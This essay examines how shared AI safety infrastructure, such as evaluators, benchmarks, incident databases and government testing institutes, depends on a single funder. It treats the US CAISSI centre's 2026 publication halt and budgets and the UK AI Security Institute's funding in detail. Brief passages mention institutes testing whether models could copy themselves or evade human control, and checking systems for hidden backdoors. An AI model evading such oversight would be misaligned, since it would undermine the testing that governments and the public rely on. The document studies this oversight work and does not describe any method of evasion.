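# Shared AI safety infrastructure that depends on one sponsor: how it fails and what keeps it running

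## What shared AI safety infrastructure is and how a sponsor can fail it

Shared AI safety infrastructure is the collection of tests, tools, records and institutions for AI safety that many parties use and few pay for. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) defines "AI safety infrastructure" more broadly, as any system or process outside an AI system that helps AI safety research and development. That definition leaves out a difficulty that comes with sharing, that the users and the payers are mostly different people. The payer, or sponsor, is a foundation, company or government that supplies the money and often the legal authority for an organisation's work. Funding fragility is the degree to which one sponsor's decision could stop, shrink or redirect that work.

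Four kinds of organisation provide most shared AI safety infrastructure. Model evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, run experiments on AI models and report what they can do and how they misbehave. Developers and governments use these reports, especially in pre-deployment testing, where outsiders examine a model before its developer releases it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four such assessors in November 2026. Incident trackers collect reports of harm from AI systems in public databases, which researchers and policymakers search for patterns. Benchmark maintainers write standard sets of tasks and publish models' scores on them, and almost everyone who compares models relies on those scores. Government institutes test models with state backing, write technical guidance and advise officials. *The 2026 Singapore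 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure evaluation infrastructure and shared incident reporting among the needs common to every area of the field.

### Why users rarely pay

Most of these outputs are public goods. One person's search of an incident database doesn't limit anyone else's, and nobody can easily charge for a report that is already public. The costs also come early, since five hundred hard test questions cost the same to write whether ten laboratories use them or ten thousand. Each user therefore does best by waiting for someone else to pay. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same free-riding among developers and states, each of which gains when others spend on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that spillovers and fixed upfront costs probably leave the world with too little exploratory safety research. *The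 Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that governments should fund benchmarks as they fund other scientific measurement, with legal insulation from the companies under test.

Firms can sell evaluations privately, but a report for one client is not a shared good. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, mentions the contractor Booz Allen as one of many companies that test AI systems for clients.

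AI developers have the money to pay for evaluations, but their strong interest in the results creates a conflict of interest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the present market with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another. An evaluator that depends on repeat business from AI developers has the same reason to be lenient.

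The worry has experimental support, though from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool and had an independent agency re-measure a sample of readings. Auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of who pays. Pollution law also sets a clear pass mark, which AI testing mostly lacks.

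Some proposals would use developers' money without giving developers control. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an intermediary that would assign auditors to companies and finance the system from industry fees. Until such a system operates widely, foundations and governments will provide most of the funding.

### Five ways a sponsor can fail

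A sponsor fails most visibly when it stops paying. It may lose interest or lose its own money, as the FTX Foundation did when the cryptocurrency business behind it collapsed in 2022. The form of the support affects how suddenly this can happen. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and treated a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers. They rated control as only partial for projects that ran on free computing credits from a technology company, which the company can withdraw at its discretion.

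A sponsor can do the same damage by delaying funding, without deciding to leave. A government may pass its budget late, or a foundation may take months to review a renewal. An organisation with six months of reserves will run out of money during an eight-month delay. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, reports that small charities wait a long time for assessment by GiveWell, a large grantmaker in global health, when they need an answer before their reserves run out.

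In shrinkage, the sponsor stays but pays less. Output usually falls by a larger percentage than the budget, because secure computers, legal advice and a core staff cost about the same at any level of output. If 60% of an evaluator's costs are fixed in this way, a 20% budget cut halves what it can spend on testing.

In redirection, the sponsor keeps paying but changes what the organisation may study, publish or say. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre, recently began reporting informally to the White House, although the centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. A sponsor could use such a reporting line to alter findings, though the line does not prove that this has happened. Redirection can also occur without any instruction. According to resource dependency theory, which Nonprofit Quarterly calls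 the best-known theory of nonprofit revenue, organisations and their funders settle on common goals, often implicitly, in exchange for stable income. Lewars recalls strategy meetings in which staff asked what Coefficient Giving, the dominant foundation in AI safety, would think of an idea, and outsiders cannot count the projects dropped for that reason.

The last failure is loss of credibility, which happens when the sponsor has a stake in the results and can affect even an organisation whose income is secure and whose work is sound. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which in turn fund evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew this would trust the assessment materially less, a test he takes from METR's own policy. METR has said that it takes no funding from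 frontier laboratories, as Curi notes, yet some White House officials and AI executives still regard the existing evaluators as too close to the leading companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that the evaluators' published independence standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Bak-Coleman's argument concerns structure and perception, and he does not show that a donor changed a finding, but perception matters a great deal to an organisation that depends on being trusted.

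Adan and colleagues hold that independent evaluation needs freedom of judgement, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and continuity over time. Withdrawal, delay and shrinkage undermine the last two, while redirection undermines freedom of judgement, even when the infrastructure is well funded.

### One funder and one jurisdiction

An organisation can have several funders and still depend on one country. If three US federal agencies each pay a third of its budget, a single election or budget dispute can affect all three. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives an example from regulation: a 2023 US executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government, and the requirement disappeared after a change of administration. Court rulings can also affect several agencies at once. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions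 have weakened the independence of US federal agencies generally, so moving a testing programme from one agency to another would not avoid the problem.

Conversely, one foundation may support offices in both London and California, which protects the work against a hostile government in either place but not against the foundation closing.

A long list of member countries also doesn't guarantee that the work is spread among them. The international network of AI safety institutes has ten members and has published three joint testing exercises. Adan and colleagues coded each member's role and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the July 2025 exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. The United States took no part in that exercise, which Singapore and the United Kingdom led. The network can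 evidently run an exercise without one large member, but it is much less clear whether it could run one without the institutes that lead.

### Measuring dependence

The concentration index is H = s₁² + s₂² + …, where s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of income from each funder. Economists call it the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It equals 1 when a single funder provides all the income. The effective number of funders is 1/H, the number of equal funders that would produce the same H. Runway is the number of months an organisation can operate on its reserves with no new income.

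In an invented example, one funder pays 90% of an organisation's costs and has a 10% chance of leaving in any year. A contract, assumed for simplicity never to fail, pays the other 10%. The concentration index is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the effective number of funders is about 1.2. The chance that the main funder leaves within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Suppose three funders replace the main one, and each pays 30% of the budget and has the same 10% chance of leaving, independently of the others. The chance that all three stay is 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the chance that at least one leaves rises to 27.1%. The chance that two or more leave is only 2.8%, and the chance that all three leave is 0.1%. The expected loss is still 9% of the budget a year, but the organisation now faces more frequent losses that it can survive instead of a rare one that it can't.

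This protection depends on the funders being independent. Funders are correlated if their money comes from the same source or would disappear for the same reason. If the three are perfectly correlated, they leave together or not at all, and the chance of losing all of them returns to 10%. Partial correlation is more realistic. Suppose an event that removes all three has a 5% chance of happening each year, and each funder's separate risk brings its total chance of leaving to 10%. The chance of losing all three is then about 5%, fifty times the 0.1% chance for independent funders.

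| Main funders | Concentration index | Effective number | At least one leaves | Two or more leave | All leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 90% | 0.82 | 1.2 | 10% | – | 10% |
| Three at 30%, independent | 0.28 | 3.6 | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Three at 30%, partly correlated | 0.28 | 3.6 | 19.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Three at 30%, perfectly correlated | 0.28 | 3.6 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The index is identical in the last three rows, so it does not show whether funding sources are correlated. Finding that out requires tracing the money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by an AI safety research nonprofit, names five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving and a Georgetown University research centre. Bak-Coleman describes the Georgetown centre as a recipient of money from effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much AI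 safety giving, so the five supporters may represent fewer than five independent sources.

How long an organisation can survive losing a funder also depends on its reserves. If the invented organisation had reserves equal to six months of costs, they would cover the gap for just under seven months after losing a funder that pays 90% of its costs, and for twenty months after losing one that pays 30%. Twenty months is long enough to apply elsewhere and wait for an answer.

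Research on nonprofits broadly supports the arithmetic. Despard, Nafziger-Mayegun and colleagues (2017), in *Does revenue diversification predict financial vulnerability among non-governmental organizations in sub-Saharan Africa?*, found that organisations with four or more types of revenue had an 87% lower probability of financial vulnerability than those with one. This is an association, and sounder organisations may attract more kinds of income. Choi, in a University of Georgia study, found that diversification made nonprofits' revenue steadier in normal times but that the effect weakened in recessions, as would happen if funders cut back at the same time. Such studies often count types of income, such as grants and fees, rather than individual payers, so they bear only indirectly on the single-sponsor problem.

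### The case for a single sponsor

A single sponsor can decide quickly, set a coherent direction for several years, and ask for one set of reports, and staff can spend their time on the work instead of on applications. The alternative is often messier than an even split among three sponsors. Adan and colleagues record that IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, ran on computing credits from five sources, each short-term and requiring its own application. Although it had more sponsors than most projects, it had no documented computing access beyond the project's end.

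Many charities also grow by concentrating their funding. In *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*, Ruvinsky quotes a specialist, Foster, as saying that 90% of nonprofits that reach $50 million draw 90% of their money from a single source. Foster accepts that total reliance is unwise but holds that the first 5 or 10% of diversification matters most. The index partly supports this, since moving from 100% to 90% dependence lowers it more than any later step of the same size. But the invented organisation is already at 90% and would still lose nine tenths of its income if its main sponsor left. For young organisations, the ASU Lodestar Center (2017) goes further and argues that vulnerability is inevitable and that guarding against it is not a strategy for achieving a mission.

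Lewars wants more large funders but concedes that a new foundation lacks the experience of an established one, and that two foundations may pay for the same thing twice. The most serious concession is the unilateralist's curse. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs approval from only the most optimistic of them. If each of three independent funders has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one backs it is 27.1%.

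He replies that a handful of funders who compare notes can restrain each other, whereas a lone funder has no peer to argue it out of a mistake. A lone funder's blind spots also become the whole field's, and one programme officer's judgement can decide whether a grantee survives. He considers funding too concentrated if nobody else could become the majority funder when the main one left. Lewars runs an advisory firm for donors and manages a fund, and he tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. His test is still a good one, and it separates cases that the index would treat alike. A one-off study can safely depend on a single grant, because it will be finished before a change in the sponsor's priorities could affect it. An incident database or a benchmark has users who will need it long after any grant ends, so relying on a single sponsor is reasonable only while somebody else could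 take over before the money runs out.

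## The US government's AI testing centre

CAISSI, the small testing centre in the US Department of Commerce, is a good example of a sponsor redirecting an organisation whose funding is stable. Congress gave it $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, but in 2026 the Trump administration removed its director, restricted what it could publish and drew its senior staff towards the White House.

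### Three names in three years

President Biden's administration founded the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST writes technical standards and does not regulate companies, so the institute relied on their goodwill. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing.

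In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also shifted its mandate towards national security and foreign AI. A month later the administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre many more tasks. The plan uses the word "should" for what agencies are to do, so none of those tasks is a legal duty.

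By October 2026 the centre had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the centre still tests ordinary commercial models. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists tasks that include running unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, checking foreign systems for hidden backdoors, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Because of that last task, a foreign regulator might reasonably hesitate to rely on the centre's test results.

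### Ten million dollars and a loan

The centre's $10 million for fiscal 2026 matched the amounts for the previous two years, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports. (A US fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named after the year in which it ends.) In the 2026 agreement, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI work as a whole and "up to" $10 million of that to the centre, so NIST could spend less than $10 million on the centre and still comply.

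The centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government technology. The Institute for Progress adds half of the loan to the appropriation and puts the centre's 2026 budget at about $15 million. It acknowledges that the loan predates the Action Plan and had a narrower purpose, mainly building evaluation tools and helping federal agencies adopt AI safely. The loan period ended on 30 September 2026. Unless some of that money is left over, the centre now has about a third less than in fiscal 2026 with an unchanged appropriation.

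The appropriation and the loan both come from the US Treasury, so the centre realistically has one funder and a concentration index of 1 for 2026. Counting them as separate funders would lower the index to about 0.56, equivalent to 1.8 equal funders.

Money was not the only limit on the work. NIST records that its AI programmes, which include the centre, received $51 million in 2025 and committed only $38.2 million of it that year. It planned to commit $70 million in 2026, apparently by adding carried-over money to that year's $56 million appropriation. The unspent money would let NIST keep working for a while if its funding fell, but it also suggests that the agency had trouble hiring or signing contracts fast enough. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that people able to test AI models can easily earn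 more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could attract them for temporary "tours of duty", and he agreed that this would take more money.

### What the work would cost

The Institute for Progress has estimated what the centre would need to carry out its assigned tasks. It started from the Action Plan and Lutnick's 2025 announcement, sorted the tasks into four groups and estimated the staff needed for each. It checked the numbers by speaking to people at leading evaluation organisations and looking at staffing in comparable bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute.

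The basic unit is one technical employee. The costing takes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs, which gives about $350,000 a year. The multiplier comes from NIST's own accounts. For a fully equipped centre, the four groups of tasks then cost:

| Group of tasks | Annual cost |
|---|---|
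| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |

These add up to $52 million, enough for about 150 people. The institute then adds one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, and 10% for other overheads. It adds another 10% to that subtotal for outside contracts and grants, and 8% for computing. Applying each ratio once gives a total between $74 million and $79 million. The published total is "up to" $84 million, so the institute probably assumes more support staff than its stated ratios imply.

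It also estimates the cost of a limited centre at $26 million. This centre could run its core tests on new American and foreign models, write basic standards and meet with industry twice a year. It could not work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or do much to guide what the intelligence services collect on foreign AI. The equipped version could do both, test more often, and help run a warning network through which banks and utilities would report AI-enabled attacks.

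Two of the costing's assumptions may make its estimate too low. First, it assumes that most engineering work will come early, because finished tests "can run for many years" before they need major updates. But AI models improve quickly, and a test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes between them, so the centre may have to keep rebuilding its tests. Second, it allots 8% to computing, between $5 million and $6 million a year. That looks low, because the same document says that finding a model's highest capabilities takes repeated experiments with different setups. The estimate could also be too high, because the institute campaigns for a larger centre. It signed an April 2026 letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asking the House for more money for NIST and CAISI, as did FAR.AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday. The $84 million also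 covers every task on the administration's list, and the cost would be lower if some of those tasks were dropped as unnecessary.

### The budget for 2027

The president's request for fiscal 2027 came close to the limited version. NIST asked for $27 million for the centre, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase that would pay for 34 new positions. Of the increase, $11 million was for rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million was for research and published evaluations. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million instead, apparently because it measures the increase from the amount Congress enacted for 2026, while the formal request uses a base that NIST had already adjusted for inflation.

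The request also set a target for NIST, which expected the increase to let it publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027, compared with four without it, and twelve a year by 2029. The administration thus proposed to judge the centre by how much it published, but restricted publication months later.

The request that included this rise would have cut the total budget of NIST, the centre's parent agency, from $1,847 million in 2026 to $854 million, according to Gates and Szakal. Much of that drop comes from removing projects that members of Congress had requested for particular places, but the rest of the budget still falls by 28%. The centre would have gained staff while the rest of NIST lost money for quantum research, biotechnology and manufacturing.

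In May the House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended "up to" $15 million for the centre, less than the president had requested. Part of that sum would have to fund a grant programme on securing AI chips and verifying their location, leaving less than $15 million for testing and standards. The committee also wanted the centre to support a new security framework for federal AI systems, which NIST would have to finish within 180 days.

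On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill text, which a notice on the text describes as a draft for use before markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion for all the departments and agencies the bill covers, and lists AI among the fields it supports at NIST. The two chambers must still agree on a single version. Meanwhile the government runs on a stopgap law, which normally continues the previous year's spending. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, that law expires on 11 December 2026, and negotiators have settled neither the funding levels nor the clauses meant to stop the administration from delaying or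 redirecting money. More than two months into the fiscal year, the centre can't yet know whether it may hire the 34 people.

### What changed while the money held

Budget cuts did not cause any of the year's main disruptions. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. (Transformer is a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving.) ABC News reports that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

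In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. The removal did not itself cancel the agreements, and two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models. But the public had lost an official account of which companies had agreed to what.

The centre also had little influence on the decisions that its tests should have informed, and no law required the people involved in them to listen to it. During 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Chris Fall, who led the centre at the time, reportedly received a briefing on the Anthropic model's abilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. Transformer concludes that their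 findings made little difference, because the outcome depended on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

### What the publication halt covered

The restriction on publishing dates from June. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing findings from its tests of frontier models, according to a letter of 26 June from Senator Budd's office (2026). Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let the research appear "to the extent possible". Transformer also describes an end to the centre's model assessment reports. In November, ABC News reported more broadly that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

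However, the centre's own page includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, a week after the *Journal* article, so the centre must have completed and published the assessment after the halt was first reported. The order therefore either was narrower than the press accounts suggest or allowed exceptions.

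An exemption for Chinese models would fit the rest of the evidence. Budd's letter praises the centre for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones and for warning developers about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Publishing such findings serves the administration's aim of promoting American AI and reveals nothing that an American company gave the centre in confidence. But one assessment isn't enough to establish an exemption, and the centre may have stopped publishing altogether later in the summer. The safest conclusion is that the halt applied at least to American frontier models, about which outsiders have the fewest other sources of information.

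Secrecy is defensible in some cases, because a detailed report on how well a model breaks into computer networks could help an attacker. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The order lets the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Budd accepted that the NSA should have a role but argued that the centre's open work could continue alongside it. The security argument also doesn't explain a halt on publishing anything about American models, since the centre could publish a summary without the dangerous details.

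### Closer to the White House

In October the administration began to change who supervises the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to AI decisions. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the new reporting arrangement had begun informally by November.

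Critics fear that the link will make the centre defer to the AI industry, since an evaluator supervised by the president's aides can't easily publish bad news about a company the president wants to promote. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should carry out such policy.

Others think the link could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They can point to the export-control decisions, in which an office two levels down in the Commerce Department had expertise but almost no influence. Kratsios has publicly supported more resources for the centre, and an official who reports to him is more likely to be included when the government decides whether to restrict a model.

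The timing weakens this hopeful reading. According to the same Reuters story, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre about six months before October, or around April. The publication halt therefore came after they had reportedly gained a share in running it, and Budd addressed his letter to the two of them. White House involvement evidently did not prevent the halt, though this does not show that either man ordered it. The argument about money is also weak. The president had already requested $27 million in the spring, but the House committee offered $15 million, and a new reporting line cannot change that decision.

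The case for greater influence is stronger, but having influence inside government is not the same as providing shared infrastructure. If the centre sends its best work privately to the White House, the president may make better decisions while researchers, companies and other governments learn less. The sponsor would then be almost the only user. Because the reports on American models are unpublished, outsiders also have very little evidence to check whether anyone has changed a finding.

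### What a law would protect

The executive branch created the centre, and no statute defines its duties. Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would change that by establishing the centre in law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June.

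To close the centre, a future administration would then need Congress to repeal or amend the law. Transformer expects this to make the centre more stable and help it attract staff. Stability matters to an engineer choosing between a government post and a job at an AI company. If the law listed the centre's duties, Congress could also check its work against them.

The bill would not guarantee the centre's funding. It authorizes $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but that only permits the spending, and Congress must still appropriate the money each year. Appropriations don't always match authorizations. The centre has received appropriations for three years without a statute of its own, and the House appropriators' $15 million is below the level that the science committee approved.

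Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer explains that House rules prevent a bill from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million for the centre. Committee chairman Brian Babin also supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. Extra money might not lead to more testing, because the number of technical experts the centre can hire is capped. Obernolte offered a second amendment to lift that cap but withdrew it too.

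Writing the centre into law would have done little about most of the events of 2026. A law that only establishes an office does not stop a president from dismissing its director, require the office to publish, or forbid its staff to brief the White House. A bill could do some of this with separate clauses, such as a fixed term for the director, a deadline for publishing each assessment with a narrow exception for secrets, and a duty to tell Congress whenever an official blocks a report. These clauses would address redirection more directly than any budget increase. Companies could still decline to submit their models, because the centre's testing agreements are voluntary.

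The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan, is a more ambitious proposal. The draft would authorize $100 million for the centre, move it from NIST to elsewhere in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing private auditors of AI models. It would also override many state AI laws. Because of that provision, the draft lost the support of most Democrats and has almost no chance of passing in the present Congress. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

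| Source of the figure | Amount a year | Would it supply money by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Yes, for one year |
| House committee's recommendation for 2027 | Up to $15 million | No, both chambers must agree |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | No, it sets a limit |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | No, Congress decides |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | No, it sets a limit |

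Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, War or State. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in a leading industry's products. The Energy Department also has supercomputers and experience of national security work. A move could reduce that conflict, but the centre would still depend on one president and one annual budget. The AI Security and Innovation Act would only commission a study of whether to move the centre. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

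### A foundation for NIST

The EPIC Act is the one proposal that would bring in a different kind of funder. It would create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit through which companies, philanthropies and others could support NIST and its parts, including the centre. Members introduced the bill in the previous Congress and again in this one. The Institute for Progress sees the foundation as a way to pay for fellowships and large joint projects with industry, which federal hiring and contracting rules make difficult. It expects appropriations to keep paying for the core work.

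That division of labour limits the protection. If Congress passed no budget, a privately funded fellowship programme might continue, but the permanent staff who run the tests would still depend on the Treasury. The government would also keep its authority over what the centre publishes, even if a foundation supplied a third of the centre's income and considerably lowered its concentration index.

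Private money could also bring back the conflict of interest that public funding avoids, because the companies with the most obvious reason to donate are those whose models the centre tests. Limiting the foundation to training and fellowships would help, and so would pooling gifts so that no donor could choose a project. But a fellow who hopes to work for a donor later may still be reluctant to criticise it.

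The executive branch could raise the centre's budget without waiting for any of these bills. The Institute for Progress suggests that NIST could shift money from its other laboratories, the Commerce Department could draw on a fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could pay the centre to run tests for them. NIST's laboratory programmes received $843.9 million for 2026, and 2% of that would roughly cover the difference between the centre's appropriation and the $27 million request. Such transfers would protect the centre from delays in Congress, but the next secretary could reverse them, and the centre would depend more heavily on the administration that restricted its publications.

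## The UK AI Security Institute and the shared work it pays for

Like CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute tests AI models for a government, but it has several times the money and has faced much less disruption. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023, and its funding has since survived a Labour election victory and a later change of prime minister. Researchers, companies and other governments rely on its tests, software, grants and international work, all of which depend on the British Treasury.

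### The budget to 2030

The institute had £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year (April to March). In the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, the Treasury allotted it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That October, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then ran the institute, published plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025).

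That is a cut of 9% from the 2025/26 level, and the plan does not adjust for inflation. If inflation ran at 2%, the Bank of England's target, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy 16% less than £66 million did in 2025/26. DSIT expected its total research budget to grow faster than inflation over the same years. It described the institute's allocation as enough to "maintain current operations", and called every figure in the plan a guide so that it could move money away from programmes that underspent or disappointed.

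A year later the government became more generous. On 24 October 2026 the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. The line about the institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the money, although the same announcement gives a yearly figure for research on AI and jobs. The institute's annual budget therefore depends on an assumption:

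| If the £120 million covers | Extra a year | Annual budget, with the planned £60 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2027/28 only | £120 million | £180 million, then back to £60 million |
| Three years from 2027/28 | £40 million | £100 million |
| Four years from 2026/27 | £30 million | £90 million |

Any of these schedules would raise the four-year total from £240 million to £360 million. The institute could hire permanent staff with £100 million a year. If it instead received £180 million for a single year, it could buy equipment and sign contracts, but it would have to let new staff go when the money ran out.

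### Six times or eight times the American budget

Comparisons put the institute's budget at either six or eight times CAISSI's because they use different American totals. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that Reuters converted about £600 million of British AI spending into $800 million, or about $1.33 to the pound. At that rate, the institute's £66 million is $88 million, just under six times the Institute for Progress's $15 million figure for CAISSI's 2026 budget, which includes half of CAISSI's technology loan. The £60 million planned for 2026/27 is $80 million, eight times CAISSI's $10 million appropriation without the loan.

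The better ratio is now eight, since the loan period ended in September 2026, and the new British money will raise it. A budget of £90 million a year would be twelve times the American appropriation. If Congress granted the president's full request of $27 million, that ratio would fall to between four and five. These ratios exclude computing. The institute lists its priority access to public computers, which cost more than £1.5 billion, separately from its budget.

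### Testing before release

Developers let the AI Security Institute examine leading models before public release. The institute says its researchers study how much a model can assist a cyberattack, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and whether it could copy itself or evade human control. Developers can use the results to fix a model before release, and the institute also informs the British government and its allies.

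The Treasury pays the researchers, but the companies control access to their models, and no British law obliges them to cooperate. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not given the institute access before release, despite an agreement at the previous November's AI summit. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name those developers. In May 2026 a minister told the Commons that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they released models, including Anthropic over its Mythos model, according to the record in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. That is a clear improvement, though "engaged" could mean anything from a briefing to weeks of testing.

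Several organisations could take over parts of this work. CAISI tests many of the same models, but it has stopped publishing findings about American ones, so other countries would learn little from it. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR can run many of the tests, though they generally lack a government's classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Any successor would also have to negotiate its own access, because a company's agreement to show an unreleased model to one organisation doesn't transfer to another.

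### Inspect and the limits of an open licence

Inspect, the institute's open-source software for testing AI models, would be much easier to hand over. A test written in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to a model, and a method of scoring the answers. A researcher can run the same test on a different model or give it to another team to repeat. Without common software, each team would have to write its own code for this, and small differences in that code can change a model's score.

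The Treasury pays for the institute's engineers to maintain Inspect. The released code has an open-source licence that lets anyone copy, use and alter it. If the institute closed, existing users could keep using the version they have or start a "fork", a separately maintained copy. Companies, nonprofit evaluators and other governments' institutes have a reason to pay for a fork.

The licence does not oblige anyone to do so. Developers keep changing how outside software connects to their models, so somebody has to keep updating Inspect. Somebody also has to fix security flaws and review contributed code. If several groups forked Inspect and changed it in different ways, their results would gradually become harder to compare. Five engineers to maintain a shared version would cost about $1.75 million a year, at the $350,000 per person that the Institute for Progress uses for CAISSI. One foundation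 or a few companies could afford that.

An open licence also cannot replace what the institute keeps private. Published software doesn't include access to unreleased models, and evaluators often have to keep the tasks secret because a model trained on the answers will score too well.

### Grants, a global report and a network

The institute says its grants for outside research total more than £15 million. It uses the word "mobilising" for this sum, so partners may supply some of it. A researcher with a signed grant is fairly safe until the grant ends, but the next round depends on the institute's budget. Private foundations could replace the money, but most of the field already depends on one of them, Coefficient Giving. If the institute stopped funding research, safety researchers would have fewer independent funders even if nobody lost a grant.

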